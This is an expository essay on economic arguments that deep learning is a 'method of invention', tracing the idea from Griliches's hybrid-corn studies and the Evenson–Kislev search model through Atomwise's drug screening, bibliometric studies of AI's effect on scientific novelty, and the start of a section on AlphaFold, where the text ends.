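# Deep learning as an "invention of a method of invention"

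## Hybrid corn and the idea of a method of inventing

A method of invention is an invention that changes how people make other inventions. In economics, the idea goes back to Zvi Griliches (1957), whose doctoral dissertation, *Hybrid Corn*, studied why farmers in some American states planted a new kind of seed years later than farmers in others. Griliches described hybrid corn as "an invention of a method of inventing, a method of breeding superior corn" for particular places. Three years later, *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) called it "an invention of a new method of innovating". The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead (1925) had already used a similar phrase in the *Nineteenth Century* chapter of *Science and the Modern World*, which calls "the invention of the method of invention" the greatest invention of that century. Whitehead was referring to a general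 shift towards quick, conscious and expected change, while Griliches meant a specific breeding procedure. In 2019, the economists Iain Cockburn, Rebecca Henderson and Scott Stern took up Griliches's narrower sense and argued that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, may be a method of invention for research in general.

A method of invention is easy to confuse with a research tool or a general-purpose technology. A research tool is anything people use to do research, whether or not it changes how they do it. An adding machine that helps a breeder total harvest weights faster is a research tool but not a method of invention, because the breeder still breeds corn the same way. Hybrid breeding is a method of invention because it replaced the earlier procedure for developing new corn. A general-purpose technology, such as the electric motor, is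 used in many sectors, prompts further innovation in them and keeps improving. One invention can be all three, as the computer plausibly is, but hybrid breeding was never used much outside agriculture.

### Making double-cross seed

Wind normally carries pollen between corn plants, so the kernels on one ear can come from the pollen of many plants. Until the 1930s, nearly all American farmers grew this open-pollinated corn and tried to improve it by saving seed from the best ears.

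To produce hybrid corn, a breeder first fertilises a plant with its own pollen, then does the same with its offspring for four or more years, discarding the poor lines. The resulting inbred lines are each very uniform but weaker and lower-yielding than the corn they came from. Crossing two unrelated inbred lines restores the vigour, and a few of the crosses are markedly better than the original varieties. The geneticist George Shull suggested this route to higher yields in 1908, and Edward East reached similar conclusions independently. Neither could make it commercially viable, because the hybrid seed had to grow on an inbred parent, which bore little of it, and the kernels were often the wrong size for planting machines.

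In 1918, Donald Jones of the Connecticut Agricultural Experiment Station proposed a solution to the problem. The breeder starts with four inbred lines, A, B, C and D, crosses A with B and C with D, and plants the two hybrids in alternating blocks. Workers then remove the tassels, which carry the male flowers, from one hybrid so that the other pollinates it. Because the seed-bearing plant is now a vigorous hybrid itself, it produces plenty of seed, which is the double-cross hybrid.

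Because inbred lines breed true, a breeder who finds a good combination can make it again every year, which nobody can do with an outstanding plant in an open-pollinated field. But seed that a farmer saves from a hybrid crop yields at least 15 percent less, so the farmer has to buy new seed from the seed company each spring.

Breeders had no theory for predicting which combinations would be good, so they had to make the crosses, grow them and weigh the harvest. Twenty inbred lines allow 190 single crosses and 14,535 double crosses, and breeders in the 1930s had thousands of lines. The best hybrid in one place also might not be the best in another. The length of the growing season, which depends largely on latitude, limits where a hybrid does well, and breeders in the Southeast had to deal with insects and diseases that were less of a problem in other regions. Each region therefore needed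 its own breeding programme.

### What Griliches used the idea for

Griliches wanted to explain the delay in the use of hybrid corn. Jones proposed the double cross in 1918, and a little hybrid seed was on sale in Connecticut by 1920, but the inbreeding and testing took up most of the following decade. In 1925 the US Department of Agriculture began a joint breeding programme with the experiment stations (public agricultural research institutes run by each state) of the Corn Belt, the corn-growing Midwest around Iowa and Illinois. It was 1931 before Pioneer, the first company to deal exclusively in hybrid seed corn, distributed a hybrid that lasted more than a few years. Griliches reports that the hybrid share of Iowa's corn acreage then rose from 6 percent in 1935 to 90 percent in 1940.

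Good hybrid seed reached the South much later than the Midwest. Griliches dated its arrival in commercial quantities by the year in which hybrids covered 10 percent of an area's corn acreage. Parts of Iowa and northern Illinois reached that mark in 1936, while some parts of Alabama and Georgia reached it only after 1948. These dates agree closely with a more technical measure, the year in which hybrids first beat open-pollinated corn by a wide margin in local yield tests (the rank correlation is 0.93).

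Griliches separated an "availability" problem from an "acceptance" problem. Southern farmers had hardly any good hybrids to plant until the mid-1940s, so the twelve-year delay can't be put down simply to their stubbornness. Jones's invention was a method of inventing, so it was of no direct use to a farmer in Georgia until somebody had used it to breed a hybrid suited to Georgia.

When seed companies entered an area depended heavily on expected profit. They went first to the areas where corn was grown most densely. Across areas, market density and date of entry have a rank correlation of 0.7, or 0.9 without the Southeast. Companies also considered the cost of entry, which was low where hybrids from a neighbouring area would grow or where a public experiment station had already bred suitable inbred lines. The stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin started early and contributed far more than the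 importance of corn in their states would suggest, and hybrids spread north faster than south. Most southern stations produced little of importance before the mid-1940s, and private seed companies also met obstacles in the Southeast. Texas, Louisiana and Florida were partial exceptions, which helps to explain why the Southwest got hybrids before the Southeast.

Acceptance also depended on profit. Griliches put the yield advantage of hybrids over open-pollinated corn at about 15 to 20 percent everywhere. That is 7.5 to 10 extra bushels an acre on land that yields 50, but only 3 or 4 on land that yields 20, so farmers in high-yielding Iowa had more reason to switch quickly. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where yields were low and erratic, hybrid seed levelled off at 30 to 60 percent of the corn acreage.

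The lags outside the United States were even longer. Evenson and Kislev (2005) write in *The Evenson-Kislev "Research As Search" Model and the Green Revolution* that farmers in West Africa got hybrid corn some 70 years after farmers in Iowa, and that farmers in Central Africa still had none.

### Research as a search for the best result

Griliches explains when a region gets its inventions. Explaining how good they are, and how much a better method improves them, requires a model of the research itself. *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) treats applied research as repeated draws from a range of possible results. A breeder tests n varieties and adopts the best one only if it beats the variety now in use.

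Their worked case is the exponential distribution, in which modest results are common and excellent ones rare. It has two parameters. One is a floor, θ, below which no result falls. The other, λ, sets the spread: results lie above the floor by 1/λ on average, so a smaller λ means a wider spread. The expected best of n trials is then

θ + (1/λ) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n).

The fractions shrink because each new trial is less likely than the one before to be the best so far. The chance is one in ten for the tenth trial and one in a hundred for the hundredth. Whenever a trial does set a record, it beats the old one by 1/λ on average.

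If the floor is zero and the mean is 1, the expected best result is 2.93 from 10 trials, 5.19 from 100, and 7.49 from 1,000. Each tenfold increase in trials adds about 2.3, so the proportional gain falls from 77 percent for the first increase to 44 percent for the second and 31 percent for the third. A tool that only makes trials cheaper therefore soon brings smaller proportional gains. If a new tool instead doubles every result a breeder could draw, and so doubles the mean, the best result also doubles, however many trials the breeder runs.

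| Trials | Expected best, mean 1 | Expected best, mean 2 | Trials needed at mean 1 to do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.93 | 5.86 | about 200 |
| 100 | 5.19 | 10.37 | about 18,000 |
| 1,000 | 7.49 | 14.97 | about 1.8 million |

As the last column shows, a breeder using brute force has to somewhat more than square the number of trials to match a doubled mean.

But the gain depends on how the mean doubles. If the tool raises the minimum from 0 to 1 without changing the spread, the mean is again 2, but every figure in the second column rises by 1, which is a gain of 34 percent at 10 trials and 13 percent at 1,000. These figures also assume an exponential distribution. With a fatter tail, where a very few results are enormously better than the rest, extra trials remain valuable. Under a Pareto distribution, every tenfold increase in trials multiplies the best result by roughly the same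 factor.

The model came out of the history of sugarcane and fits that history well. From 1880 to 1939 a station in Barbados bred cane by selecting among seedlings from random crosses. Evenson and Kislev count ten important commercial varieties from this work between 1902 and 1912, one between 1914 and 1928, and one more, with three minor ones, by 1939. In 1929 the station began a second programme, in which breeders chose the parents for particular traits. It produced 14 commercially important varieties in ten years. During that decade the old programme tested about 13,000 seedlings for each success. The new one needed 1,800 for each of its first five and 2,700 for each of the next nine, so diminishing returns were already setting in again.

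If nothing refreshes the distribution, research in the model eventually stops, because another trial costs more than it is expected to bring in. If basic research raises the floor at a steady rate and breeders run a constant number of trials, the varieties in use eventually improve at that same rate. Running more trials widens their lead over the floor but doesn't make them improve faster in the long run. In these terms, a method of invention gives people a different distribution to draw from, while an ordinary research tool lets them draw faster from the one they have.

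### Did hybrids win because breeders dropped everything else?

The economist Jean-Pierre Berlan and the geneticist Richard Lewontin reject most of the success story. *The political economy of hybrid corn* (Berlan and Lewontin, 1986) argues that from about 1921 research money and talent went into hybrids and breeders in effect abandoned every alternative. The main alternative was mass selection, in which the breeder saves seed from the best plants each year, lets them interbreed and starts again. The paper attributes this shift to commercial interests, because a farmer can resow a selected variety indefinitely but must buy hybrid seed every year. Henry A. Wallace, who founded Pioneer in 1926, had earlier advised his father, the incoming Secretary of Agriculture, to replace the government's traditional corn breeding with hybrid work. If this is right, Griliches credited the method with gains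 that came from an unprecedented breeding effort, and the same effort might have done as much for open-pollinated corn.

Part of the dispute concerns the size of hybrids' early yield advantage, for which there are good records. Iowa ran tests in which farmers grew hybrids and open-pollinated varieties in adjacent fields under the same cultivation. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests*, tabulates 166 district averages from 1926 to 1940, and hybrids yielded at least 1 percent more in all but two. The margin was modest. Meyers and Rhode (2021), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, put it at about 10 percent for 1928 to 1932, which agrees with the 7 to 11 percent that Berlan and Lewontin accept. Griliches's estimate of 15 to 20 percent looks too high for those years. Sutch traced it to publications from 1940 and later, none of which covered the period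 of first adoption.

Sutch goes further and doubts that hybrids were clearly profitable in 1936. In the calculation Meyers and Rhode quote, seed cost $6 a bushel and a bushel planted two acres. With corn at 32 cents a bushel, a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to cover the cost, and the tests showed four to six. The result depends heavily on how many acres a bushel of seed planted. Berlan and Lewontin say seven, and at that rate fewer than three extra bushels an acre would have been enough.

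Berlan and Lewontin also point out that between 1937 and 1945, while hybrids were taking over, corn yields grew by only 2.8 percent a year, whereas wheat yields grew by 4.4 percent without any hybrids. This is a good reason not to assume that hybrid seed caused the national rise in corn yields, since fertiliser and machinery were changing at the same time. But it is weak evidence that hybrids gave no advantage, because comparing two crops does not hold soil, weather and cultivation constant, as the adjacent plots in Iowa do.

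It is harder to settle whether selection could have kept up, because hardly anyone tried it for a quarter of a century. Berlan and Lewontin seem to be largely right that breeders abandoned it. According to a review of the breeding literature, *Open-Pollinated vs. Hybrid Maize Cultivars* (2011), most university corn programmes turned to inbreeding after 1922, when Frederick Richey of the Department of Agriculture declared it the only sound basis for improvement. Richey's own data did not support that claim. Hybrids did no better on average than their open-pollinated parents, and the case for them rested on the best few. In the search model, a few very good results are a good reason to back a method, since the breeder keeps only the best. But Richey did not judge the other methods by their best results, though some had also produced large gains.

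Selection worked when breeders returned to it in the 1940s and 1950s. Several years of selection raised the yield of Hays Golden, an open-pollinated variety from Nebraska, by 40 percent, while the early successful hybrids had often yielded 9 to 40 percent more than open-pollinated varieties. *Open-Pollinated vs. Hybrid Maize Cultivars* gives typical gains from selection of about 82 kilograms per hectare a year, compared with 66 for a hybrid programme running since 1930. The review acknowledges that this comparison may overstate the advantage of selection. Hays Golden stopped improving after 12 rounds, and selecting single plants for yield often delays ripening and does not strengthen weak stalks. The more powerful form of selection also relied on field-trial designs that breeders did not have until the 1940s, so in 1922 they were not choosing between two fully developed methods.

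Hybrids today often outyield open-pollinated corn by 50 to 100 percent or more. This gap overstates the contribution of the hybrid method, because hybrids have had some eighty years of intensive breeding and open-pollinated corn has had very little. A fair estimate would require a comparison with another breeding method that had the same funding and number of breeders, but American corn never had one. Griliches's account of why hybrids came later to the South doesn't depend on such an estimate, because it assumes only that hybrids were worth growing and had to be bred separately for each region.

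## The case that deep learning is a general method of invention

Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, argue that deep learning could do for research in many fields what hybrid breeding did for corn. They observe that many kinds of research get stuck on prediction or classification. A chemist may want to know which of a million molecules will bind to a protein, or a geneticist which mutations cause a disease. Finding out usually meant running the experiment or paying an expert to look. A neural network can instead learn from past cases. It passes inputs through layers of adjustable weights, and training changes those weights to reduce the difference between the network's output and the known result. Once trained, the network can make each further prediction with very little computation.

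Easier prediction could speed up searches that researchers already carry out and let them take on problems they had considered hopeless. Cockburn and colleagues compare deep learning with the optical lens. Spectacles were useful, but microscopes and telescopes mattered far more because they let people study things nobody had seen before.

Their economic argument, which cites Evenson and Kislev, is mostly about cheaper search. But in the search model of research, cheaper trials alone soon bring smaller proportional gains. The claim that deep learning is a method of invention therefore depends more on whether it gives researchers better candidates to test or lets them work on problems they could not work on before.

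### Four kinds of technology

Cockburn and colleagues use a two-by-two table to separate deep learning from other technologies, including other branches of AI.

| | Not a general-purpose technology | General-purpose technology |
|---|---|---|
| **Not a method of invention** | Industrial robots | Robots that sense and react, such as autonomous vehicles |
| **Method of invention** | Fixed algorithms, such as those for fMRI brain scans | Deep learning |

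An industrial robot repeats a programmed task in a controlled setting, often a cage in a car factory. It makes production cheaper but hardly affects research. Robots that sense and react to their surroundings could spread to many sectors, though people would still use them mainly for production and transport. Cockburn and colleagues allow for exceptions, such as the space probes planetary scientists rely on.

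Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records brain activity, and the algorithms that process the scans gave neuroscientists a new way to do experiments. But those algorithms were written for one purpose and aren't useful in a field like metallurgy. Deep learning goes in the last cell because its basic algorithms can learn from molecules, medical images or shopping records.

The table classifies whole technologies, but a technology's effect on research depends on how it is used. A neural network that counts cells in place of a laboratory technician is only a research tool in that use. Deep learning could be a method of invention in drug discovery but not in another field that uses it just as much.

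### Atomwise, from 2015 to 2026

The chapter's main example is Atomwise, a San Francisco start-up that used deep learning to look for drugs. Drug companies usually begin with high-throughput screening, in which machines test a large library of physical compounds against a target protein. "Docking" programs, which use a scoring formula to estimate how well a molecule fits the protein, are cheaper but not very accurate.

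Atomwise replaced the formula with a neural network. *AtomNet* (Wallach, Dzamba and Heifets, 2015) describes a program that places a molecule in the protein's binding site, divides the space around it into a fine three-dimensional grid and records what is in each cell. The network uses this record to estimate the probability that the molecule is active. It also learns which arrangements of atoms matter. One of its filters came to detect sulfonamides, a common chemical group, without being programmed to.

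Cockburn and colleagues quote the company's claim that its networks "far surpass" docking. The benchmark score is the chance that a program ranks a random active molecule above a random inactive one, so guessing scores 0.5. AtomNet reached 0.9 on 59 of 102 proteins, while the docking program Smina did so on one. But 72 of the 102 proteins were in AtomNet's training set, and it reached 0.9 on 14 of the other 30. A harder test used inactive molecules that had actually failed in the laboratory, some of them very similar to active ones. AtomNet reached 0.9 on only 10 of 149 proteins in that test, and Smina on none. AtomNet was clearly better than Smina, but much less reliable than the first result suggests.

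A later study is more informative, because laboratories physically tested the molecules that AtomNet picked. *AI is a viable alternative to high throughput screening* (Wallach, Bernard and colleagues, 2024) covers 296 proteins that academic groups wanted to target. The groups tested about 85 compounds each and found at least one active compound for 215 of the proteins, or 73 percent. High-throughput screening usually succeeds about 50 percent of the time, according to the study. For 70 percent of the proteins, AtomNet's training data contained no active molecule for that protein or any close relative, but the share of compounds that worked was similar for these proteins and the rest.

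In 22 projects of its own, Atomwise searched a catalogue of 16 billion molecules that a supplier could make on demand, then ordered and tested about 440 per target. Physical screening requires compounds that have already been made, but Atomwise could screen molecules by computer first, and most molecules in such catalogues have never been made. This is the best evidence in the Atomwise case that the method itself changed, since chemists were choosing from a collection several thousand times larger than a physical screening library.

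The study has limits. Atomwise ran it, and nobody screened the same compounds both computationally and physically. When laboratories retested the active compounds from 49 of the academic projects, only about half were active again, although Wallach and colleagues say that the share can be much lower for physical screening. An active compound also needs much more development before it can become a drug.

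The industry has been slow to switch to computer screening. Wallach and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of 156 drug candidates that had reached clinical development, which found that only 1 percent came from computer screening of any kind. A more recent review, *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis*, still calls high-throughput screening the principal route to starting compounds. Academic groups have had some success with AtomNet. *AI-based discovery and cryoEM structural elucidation of a KATP channel pharmacochaperone* describes how one group used it to search about 2.5 million compounds for molecules that bind to a potassium channel.

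When the chapter came out, no drug found with these methods had reached the market, and Atomwise still has none on the market. In 2023 Atomwise named its first development candidate, a molecule that inhibits TYK2, a protein involved in inflammatory disease. Endpoints News' *'Faster isn't better'* reported that the company was moving away from its hundreds of partnerships to develop drugs itself. By June 2024 the candidate had been tested in preclinical models of psoriasis, according to BioWorld's *Allosteric TYK2 inhibitor demonstrates efficacy in preclinical models of psoriasis* (2024). The company changed its name to Numerion Labs in 2025, according to YesPress' *Numerion Labs*. The Web Radar's directory entry, *Numerion Labs*, describes it as a "preclinical pharma company".

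Eleven years without a drug does not by itself show that AtomNet has failed, since thirteen years passed between Jones's proposal for the double cross and Pioneer's first lasting hybrid. But AtomNet mainly improves the first step of drug discovery, and most of the work of turning an active compound into a medicine comes afterwards.

### What the publication counts show

Cockburn and colleagues also looked for signs of a wider shift. They used keywords and patent classes to sort 95,840 publications from 1990 to 2015 and 13,615 US patents from 1990 to 2014 into learning, robotics and symbolic systems. Symbolic systems, which dominated early AI, are programs that reason with explicit rules. Learning made up 61 percent of the publications but only 28 percent of the patents. Robotics had the largest share of patents, at about 40 percent.

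They then compared publications in 2004–06 with publications in 2013–15, field by field. Some of their counts are as follows.

| Field | Learning, 2004–06 | Learning, 2013–15 | Growth | Robotics, 2004–06 | Robotics, 2013–15 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 258 | 600 | 133% | 33 | 65 | 97% |
| Medicine | 231 | 516 | 123% | 69 | 83 | 20% |
| Neuroscience | 271 | 970 | 258% | 31 | 139 | 348% |
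| Materials science | 209 | 429 | 105% | 36 | 225 | 525% |
| Chemistry | 325 | 490 | 51% | 24 | 92 | 283% |
| Physics | 343 | 388 | 13% | 52 | 122 | 135% |
| Mathematics | 417 | 414 | −1% | 45 | 80 | 78% |
| Computer science | 3,889 | 4,582 | 18% | 1,431 | 1,322 | −8% |

Learning papers more than doubled in biology, medicine and materials science and more than tripled in neuroscience, while in computer science they grew by only 18 percent. The shift towards applications is clearest after 2009. By the end of 2015, nearly two-thirds of all AI publications were in fields outside computer science. (The Web of Science data stopped in September 2015, so Cockburn and colleagues scaled up that year's counts by a third.)

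This is fairly good evidence that learning methods were spreading, as a general-purpose technology should. It is little evidence of whether they changed how anyone did research. A biologist who runs the usual experiment and analyses the results with a neural network adds one paper to the count, and so does a biologist whose experiment would have been impossible without one. Cockburn and colleagues partly concede this, saying that the data support "at least one" of their hypotheses, the one about general-purpose technology, and that it is probably too early to look for knowledge flowing between deep learning and the fields that use it.

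Another difficulty is that robotics, which Cockburn and colleagues do not consider a method of invention, also grew rapidly in other sciences. Across the ten listed fields other than computer science and telecommunications, robotics papers grew by 144 percent in total and learning papers by 79 percent, though robotics started from a much smaller base and learning added about four times as many papers (2,076 against 508). So rapid growth in other sciences can't be what makes learning a method of invention.

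The keywords are also a poor guide to deep learning. Computer vision counts as robotics, although deep learning's best-known early success was in recognising images, and natural language processing counts as symbolic systems. Some of the growth in robotics papers may therefore belong to deep learning. Errors in the other direction are just as likely. The learning keywords include "Logic theorist", the name of a symbolic program from the 1950s, as well as "decision-making" and "neural networks", which could pick up neuroscience papers about how animals choose or how real neurons connect. This makes the large rise in neuroscience especially hard to interpret.

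### What would follow if they are right

If deep learning makes search much cheaper, Cockburn and colleagues expect research organisations to spend more on computing and data and less on skilled staff. Newcomers might more easily enter fields where the data and algorithms are free. But fewer people might take years to master a specialty, so breakthroughs that require such expertise might become rarer. Cockburn and colleagues also warn that replacing skilled technical staff could "break science" in some fields by removing the jobs in which researchers train.

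They also expect more prediction without understanding. Science has usually looked for a few causes that explain many facts, whereas a neural network can predict well without giving its users any explanation. In their example, a network trained on X-ray images quickly finds the double helix of DNA, but it probably takes a person with wider biological knowledge to see that the structure suggests how heredity works. They were writing about the narrow prediction systems of the 2010s, so the example is a weaker guide to systems that can also draw on the scientific literature.

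Their main policy concern is data. Anyone can use the basic algorithms, but a company can keep its training data to itself. Companies may therefore race to collect data in each sector, duplicating one another's work, and the winner may be able to shut out rivals for years. Cockburn and colleagues want institutions that encourage data sharing and credit the people who supply the data. They acknowledge that in most sectors no company had yet shut out its rivals. More than twenty firms were doing significant research on autonomous vehicles, for instance, and none had a decisive lead.

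In *Comment on "The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation"*, the economist Matthew Mitchell (2019) doubts that the technology is useful only for innovation. Mitchell calls machine learning "a sophisticated sort of mimicking" because it finds what has worked and exploits it. A news aggregator is a useful new service, but some publishers say it infringes their copyright, and Mitchell thinks it is both innovation and imitation. The distinction matters for policy because inventors often need less protection from patents and copyright if AI makes inventing cheaper, but usually need more if it makes copying cheaper.

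Drug discovery offers some evidence on how far AI imitates known compounds. Wallach and colleagues at Atomwise compared compounds from AI drug patents with those from earlier patents for six clinical-stage programmes, and found them strikingly similar. Atomwise had a commercial interest in making that comparison. Its own procedure discards any molecule too similar to a known active one, so the degree of imitation seems to depend partly on what users ask for.

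Mitchell also sees drawbacks to making companies share data. A good search engine attracts users, whose searches supply data that improve it. Mitchell likens this to a hammer that needs nails and also produces them. Forcing a company to share its data helps its rivals but reduces the reward for building the search engine, and sharing personal data may also violate people's privacy. Mitchell does not say how to weigh these effects.

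### Extending the claim to generative AI

The 2019 chapter predates ChatGPT and deals mainly with systems that predict and classify. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), by four economists at the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve Board, makes a similar argument for generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code. It compares three kinds of invention. Inventions like the light bulb raise productivity growth only until everyone has one. General-purpose technologies, such as the electric dynamo, and methods of invention, such as the compound microscope, raise it for longer.

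Their definition of a method of invention is looser than the one that fits hybrid corn. It covers anything that makes research more efficient by improving observation, analysis, communication or organisation, so many ordinary research tools would qualify. The revised version, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, gives examples of each:

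- **Observation:** generative models can fill in missing or blurred parts of an image, such as a telescope's picture of a distant galaxy, more accurately than methods that simply smooth over the gaps.
- **Analysis:** language models can measure attitudes and biases in large collections of text, which lets social scientists study questions that were previously intractable.
- **Communication:** researchers can use them to draft literature reviews, grant applications and slides. Whether this saves time after checking and editing is, the economists say, an open question.
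- **Organisation:** "digital twins", which are computer models of a physical system, may let smaller institutions do research on drugs and materials.

Better drafting of grant applications could save researchers a lot of time without changing how they make discoveries. Digital twins are closer to a method of invention in the stricter sense, because a researcher could test ideas on the model first. However, the economists describe these as emerging applications.

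Their evidence is mostly about how much people use AI. An index of AI-related US patents began rising in 2018 and has been 50 percent above its earlier level since 2019. They link the rise to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, introduced in 2017. But patents usually take about two years to issue, so the first part of the rise probably reflects work done before then, and the overall index did not climb again after ChatGPT appeared. The patents are also for AI itself, so they don't show whether AI helped anyone invent other things.

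Anthropic's data on millions of conversations with its Claude models are more relevant. Computer and mathematical workers account for the most use relative to their share of employment, and scientists are not far behind. This shows that researchers find the models worth using, but not what they gain from them. The economists also counted companies that mentioned AI within ten words of terms such as "research" or "discover" in conference calls with investors. The number jumped to about 60 a quarter in 2023, but a company that mentioned its research on AI would count too.

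The economists have become more cautious in their claims about generative AI as a general-purpose technology and a method of invention. In 2025 they wrote that they "show" it has the characteristics of both. In the 2026 abstract they refer to "suggestive evidence", although in the conclusion they still report "strong evidence" that it has the potential to be both. They expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity but are very unsure of its size and timing.

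One reservation about deep learning in science is that language models may learn only rules of thumb rather than the underlying structure of what they describe. Researchers disagree about this, and Baily and colleagues argue that a system without a model of that structure could not state fundamental laws. The work they cite on this question dates from 2022 to early 2025, so it concerns much weaker models than today's.

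Their other reservations are about the economy. Many companies would have to reorganise to benefit, and investors may be building more data centres than anyone will need. Computing's surge in productivity came some fifty years after the invention of the transistor. Earlier machine learning and other information technology contributed to recent growth, and that contribution may now be fading. If so, generative AI would have to replace it just to keep productivity growing at its recent rate.

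## The case that deep learning mostly speeds up existing lines of research

On the rival view, deep learning makes scientists more productive but doesn't change what they can discover. A neural network needs many past cases to learn from. A field usually has them only where people have worked for years and already agree on what to measure, so scientists use neural networks there. They answer more of the same questions, and they collect more citations because so many colleagues work on those questions too. Problems with little data then look slow and unrewarding by comparison, and fewer scientists work on them. If this is right, deep learning gives most scientists who use it a faster way to do existing research rather than a new method of invention.

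The two views may also be right about different generations of AI. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things people already know. In these models, weak or moderately capable AI makes it easier to work in well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. They turn to more novel questions only once AI is capable enough.

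| | Faster work on existing lines | Method of invention |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and citations per scientist | Rise | Rise |
| Where scientists use it | Where data are plentiful | Also where people knew little before |
| Range of topics | Same or narrower | Probably wider |
| Older procedures | Carry on, with less labour | Give way to new ones |

More papers and citations would fit either view. The range of research topics is better evidence, but it isn't decisive, because a method of invention can also narrow a field. Corn breeders, for example, took up hybrids and dropped nearly everything else.

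### Do papers that use AI cover less ground?

Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2022) ran an early test in *Artificial intelligence in science*. They collected 1.08 million papers from the 100 health journals that had published the most neural-network research, and used 356,037 of them in their main comparisons. They measured recombinatorial novelty, the extent to which a paper joins areas of knowledge that nobody had joined before. A paper scores if it cites two journals that no earlier paper in the sample had cited together, as long as another paper cites the same pair within three years. The score is higher if the two journals are rarely cited with the same other journals, since they then probably belong to distant areas.

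When Bianchini and colleagues counted only pairs of health journals, neural-network papers were 18.6 percent less novel than other papers and about three percentage points less likely to contain any new pair. Across all sciences there was no significant difference. Neural-network papers received 10.3 percent more citations on average, though their citation counts varied more. The results held when the team left out neuroscience, where "neural network" may refer to real neurons, and when they compared each paper with a similar one from the same journal and year.

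The journals a paper cites are only a crude guide to whether its ideas are new, because a paper can report a great discovery while citing the usual journals, or cite an unusual pair without reporting anything new. The number of health-journal pairs in each paper may also explain some of the 18.6 percent. A paper with 40 references, all to health journals, contains 780 such pairs. If ten of the references are to computer science journals instead, only 435 health pairs remain, so the paper has fewer chances to include an unusual one. The comparisons control for the total number of references but not for how many are to health journals.

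Bianchini and colleagues nonetheless call AI an "emerging general method of invention" because of its potential for impact. That is a much looser test than Griliches's. Under his test, their results favour the view that deep learning mostly speeds up existing lines of research.

Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026) analyzed 1.13 million papers published between 2004 and 2024 in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. AI papers were 16.1 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth of their field for unusual combinations of cited journals. They were also 4.8 to 11.6 points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity, a score that averages novelty and citations.

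The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Ding and colleagues count references to computer science, so a cancer paper that cites a machine-learning conference can be counted as an unusual combination just because it used the method. Bianchini and colleagues calculated novelty with and without such references for this reason. Ding and colleagues' breakdown also suggests that these references matter. Papers that applied existing AI models had the largest advantage in unusual combinations (19.1 points) but the smallest in introducing phrases that later papers reused (2.3 points). Papers that adapted a model to a particular problem had a 10.2-point advantage in new phrases, which is better evidence of new ideas than the headline figure, although some of the phrases may just be names for new networks.

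*Artificial Intelligence in Science*, a European Commission working paper by Bianchini, Di Girolamo and colleagues (2025), measured novelty by looking for new words, phrases and combinations of them, rather than by looking at cited journals. Across about 3 million documents from 80 fields, it found that AI had a positive effect on novelty and citations overall, but little or no effect in some fields and a negative one in a few. The effect was stronger where knowledge is fragmented, as in genetic diagnosis and research on drug targets, than in areas such as industrial engineering. This counts against the idea that AI helps only with settled questions, but not against the idea that it needs plentiful data, because genetics has a great deal of data as well as fragmented knowledge. The measure can also mislead, because the first paper to try a new type of network on an old disease creates a new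 combination of words even if it continues an existing line of research.

These studies score papers one at a time. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, measured how wide a range of subjects AI papers cover as a group. They took 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published from 1980 to 2025, and used a language model to pick out the 311,000 that used AI. Another model turned each title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. For each science, they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 others at random and measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers, and the gap appeared in all six sciences.

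Hao and colleagues take this to mean that AI adoption shrinks the range of topics scientists study. But the figure compares two groups of papers and does not track science over time. AI papers make up only 0.75 percent of the total, so adding them to the rest would hardly narrow the overall range unless they displaced more unusual work. Papers that share a technique also tend to share vocabulary, which would place them closer together in this space. Comparing AI papers with papers that share another technique, such as mass spectrometry, would show how much of the gap is specific to AI.

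Their evidence on data supports the rival view more strongly. They found that a topic's popularity, earlier impact and funding explained almost none of the clustering of AI use in certain topics, while the amount of available data seemed to matter a good deal. *When AI Meets Science* (2026), which covers 46 fields, also finds that AI papers cluster in fewer topics than other papers, and that journals retract AI papers more often.

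### Do stronger scientists simply adopt AI sooner?

Hao and colleagues report that scientists who use AI publish 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who don't and receive 4.84 times the citations. Junior scientists who use it also lead their first project 1.37 years sooner. AI may not explain all of these differences, because productive scientists may be quicker to take up new tools. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, cite a study by Yu that found highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

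The way AI scientists are counted may widen the gap further. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues count anyone with at least one AI paper as an AI scientist. Suppose that 0.75 percent of papers, distributed at random, used AI. A scientist with 5 papers would have about a 4 percent chance of having written an AI paper, and a scientist with 50 would have a 31 percent chance. AI scientists would then be more productive on average even if AI did nothing for them.

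Hao and colleagues also compared scientists whose early careers were similar, and the advantage remained. This makes it less likely that the whole gap comes from who adopts AI, but these scientists can still differ in ambition, funding or skill, and Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Although the threefold gap is good evidence about which scientists use AI, it is weak evidence about how much AI helps them.

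### AlphaFold

AlphaFold makes a better test because it arrived suddenly and does one clearly defined task. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists need to know the shape to understand how the protein works. Determining it by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Biologists have determined the shapes of about 130,000 distinct proteins this way, less than 0.1 percent of those whose amino-acid sequences they know.

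Google DeepMind's AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. In a blind contest in 2020, it averaged nearly 90 on a scale where the judges treat 90 as equal to an experimental result. Through 2016, winning teams had rarely scored above 40. DeepMind released 365,000 predicted structures for free in July 2021, and a year later its predictions covered more than 200 million proteins.

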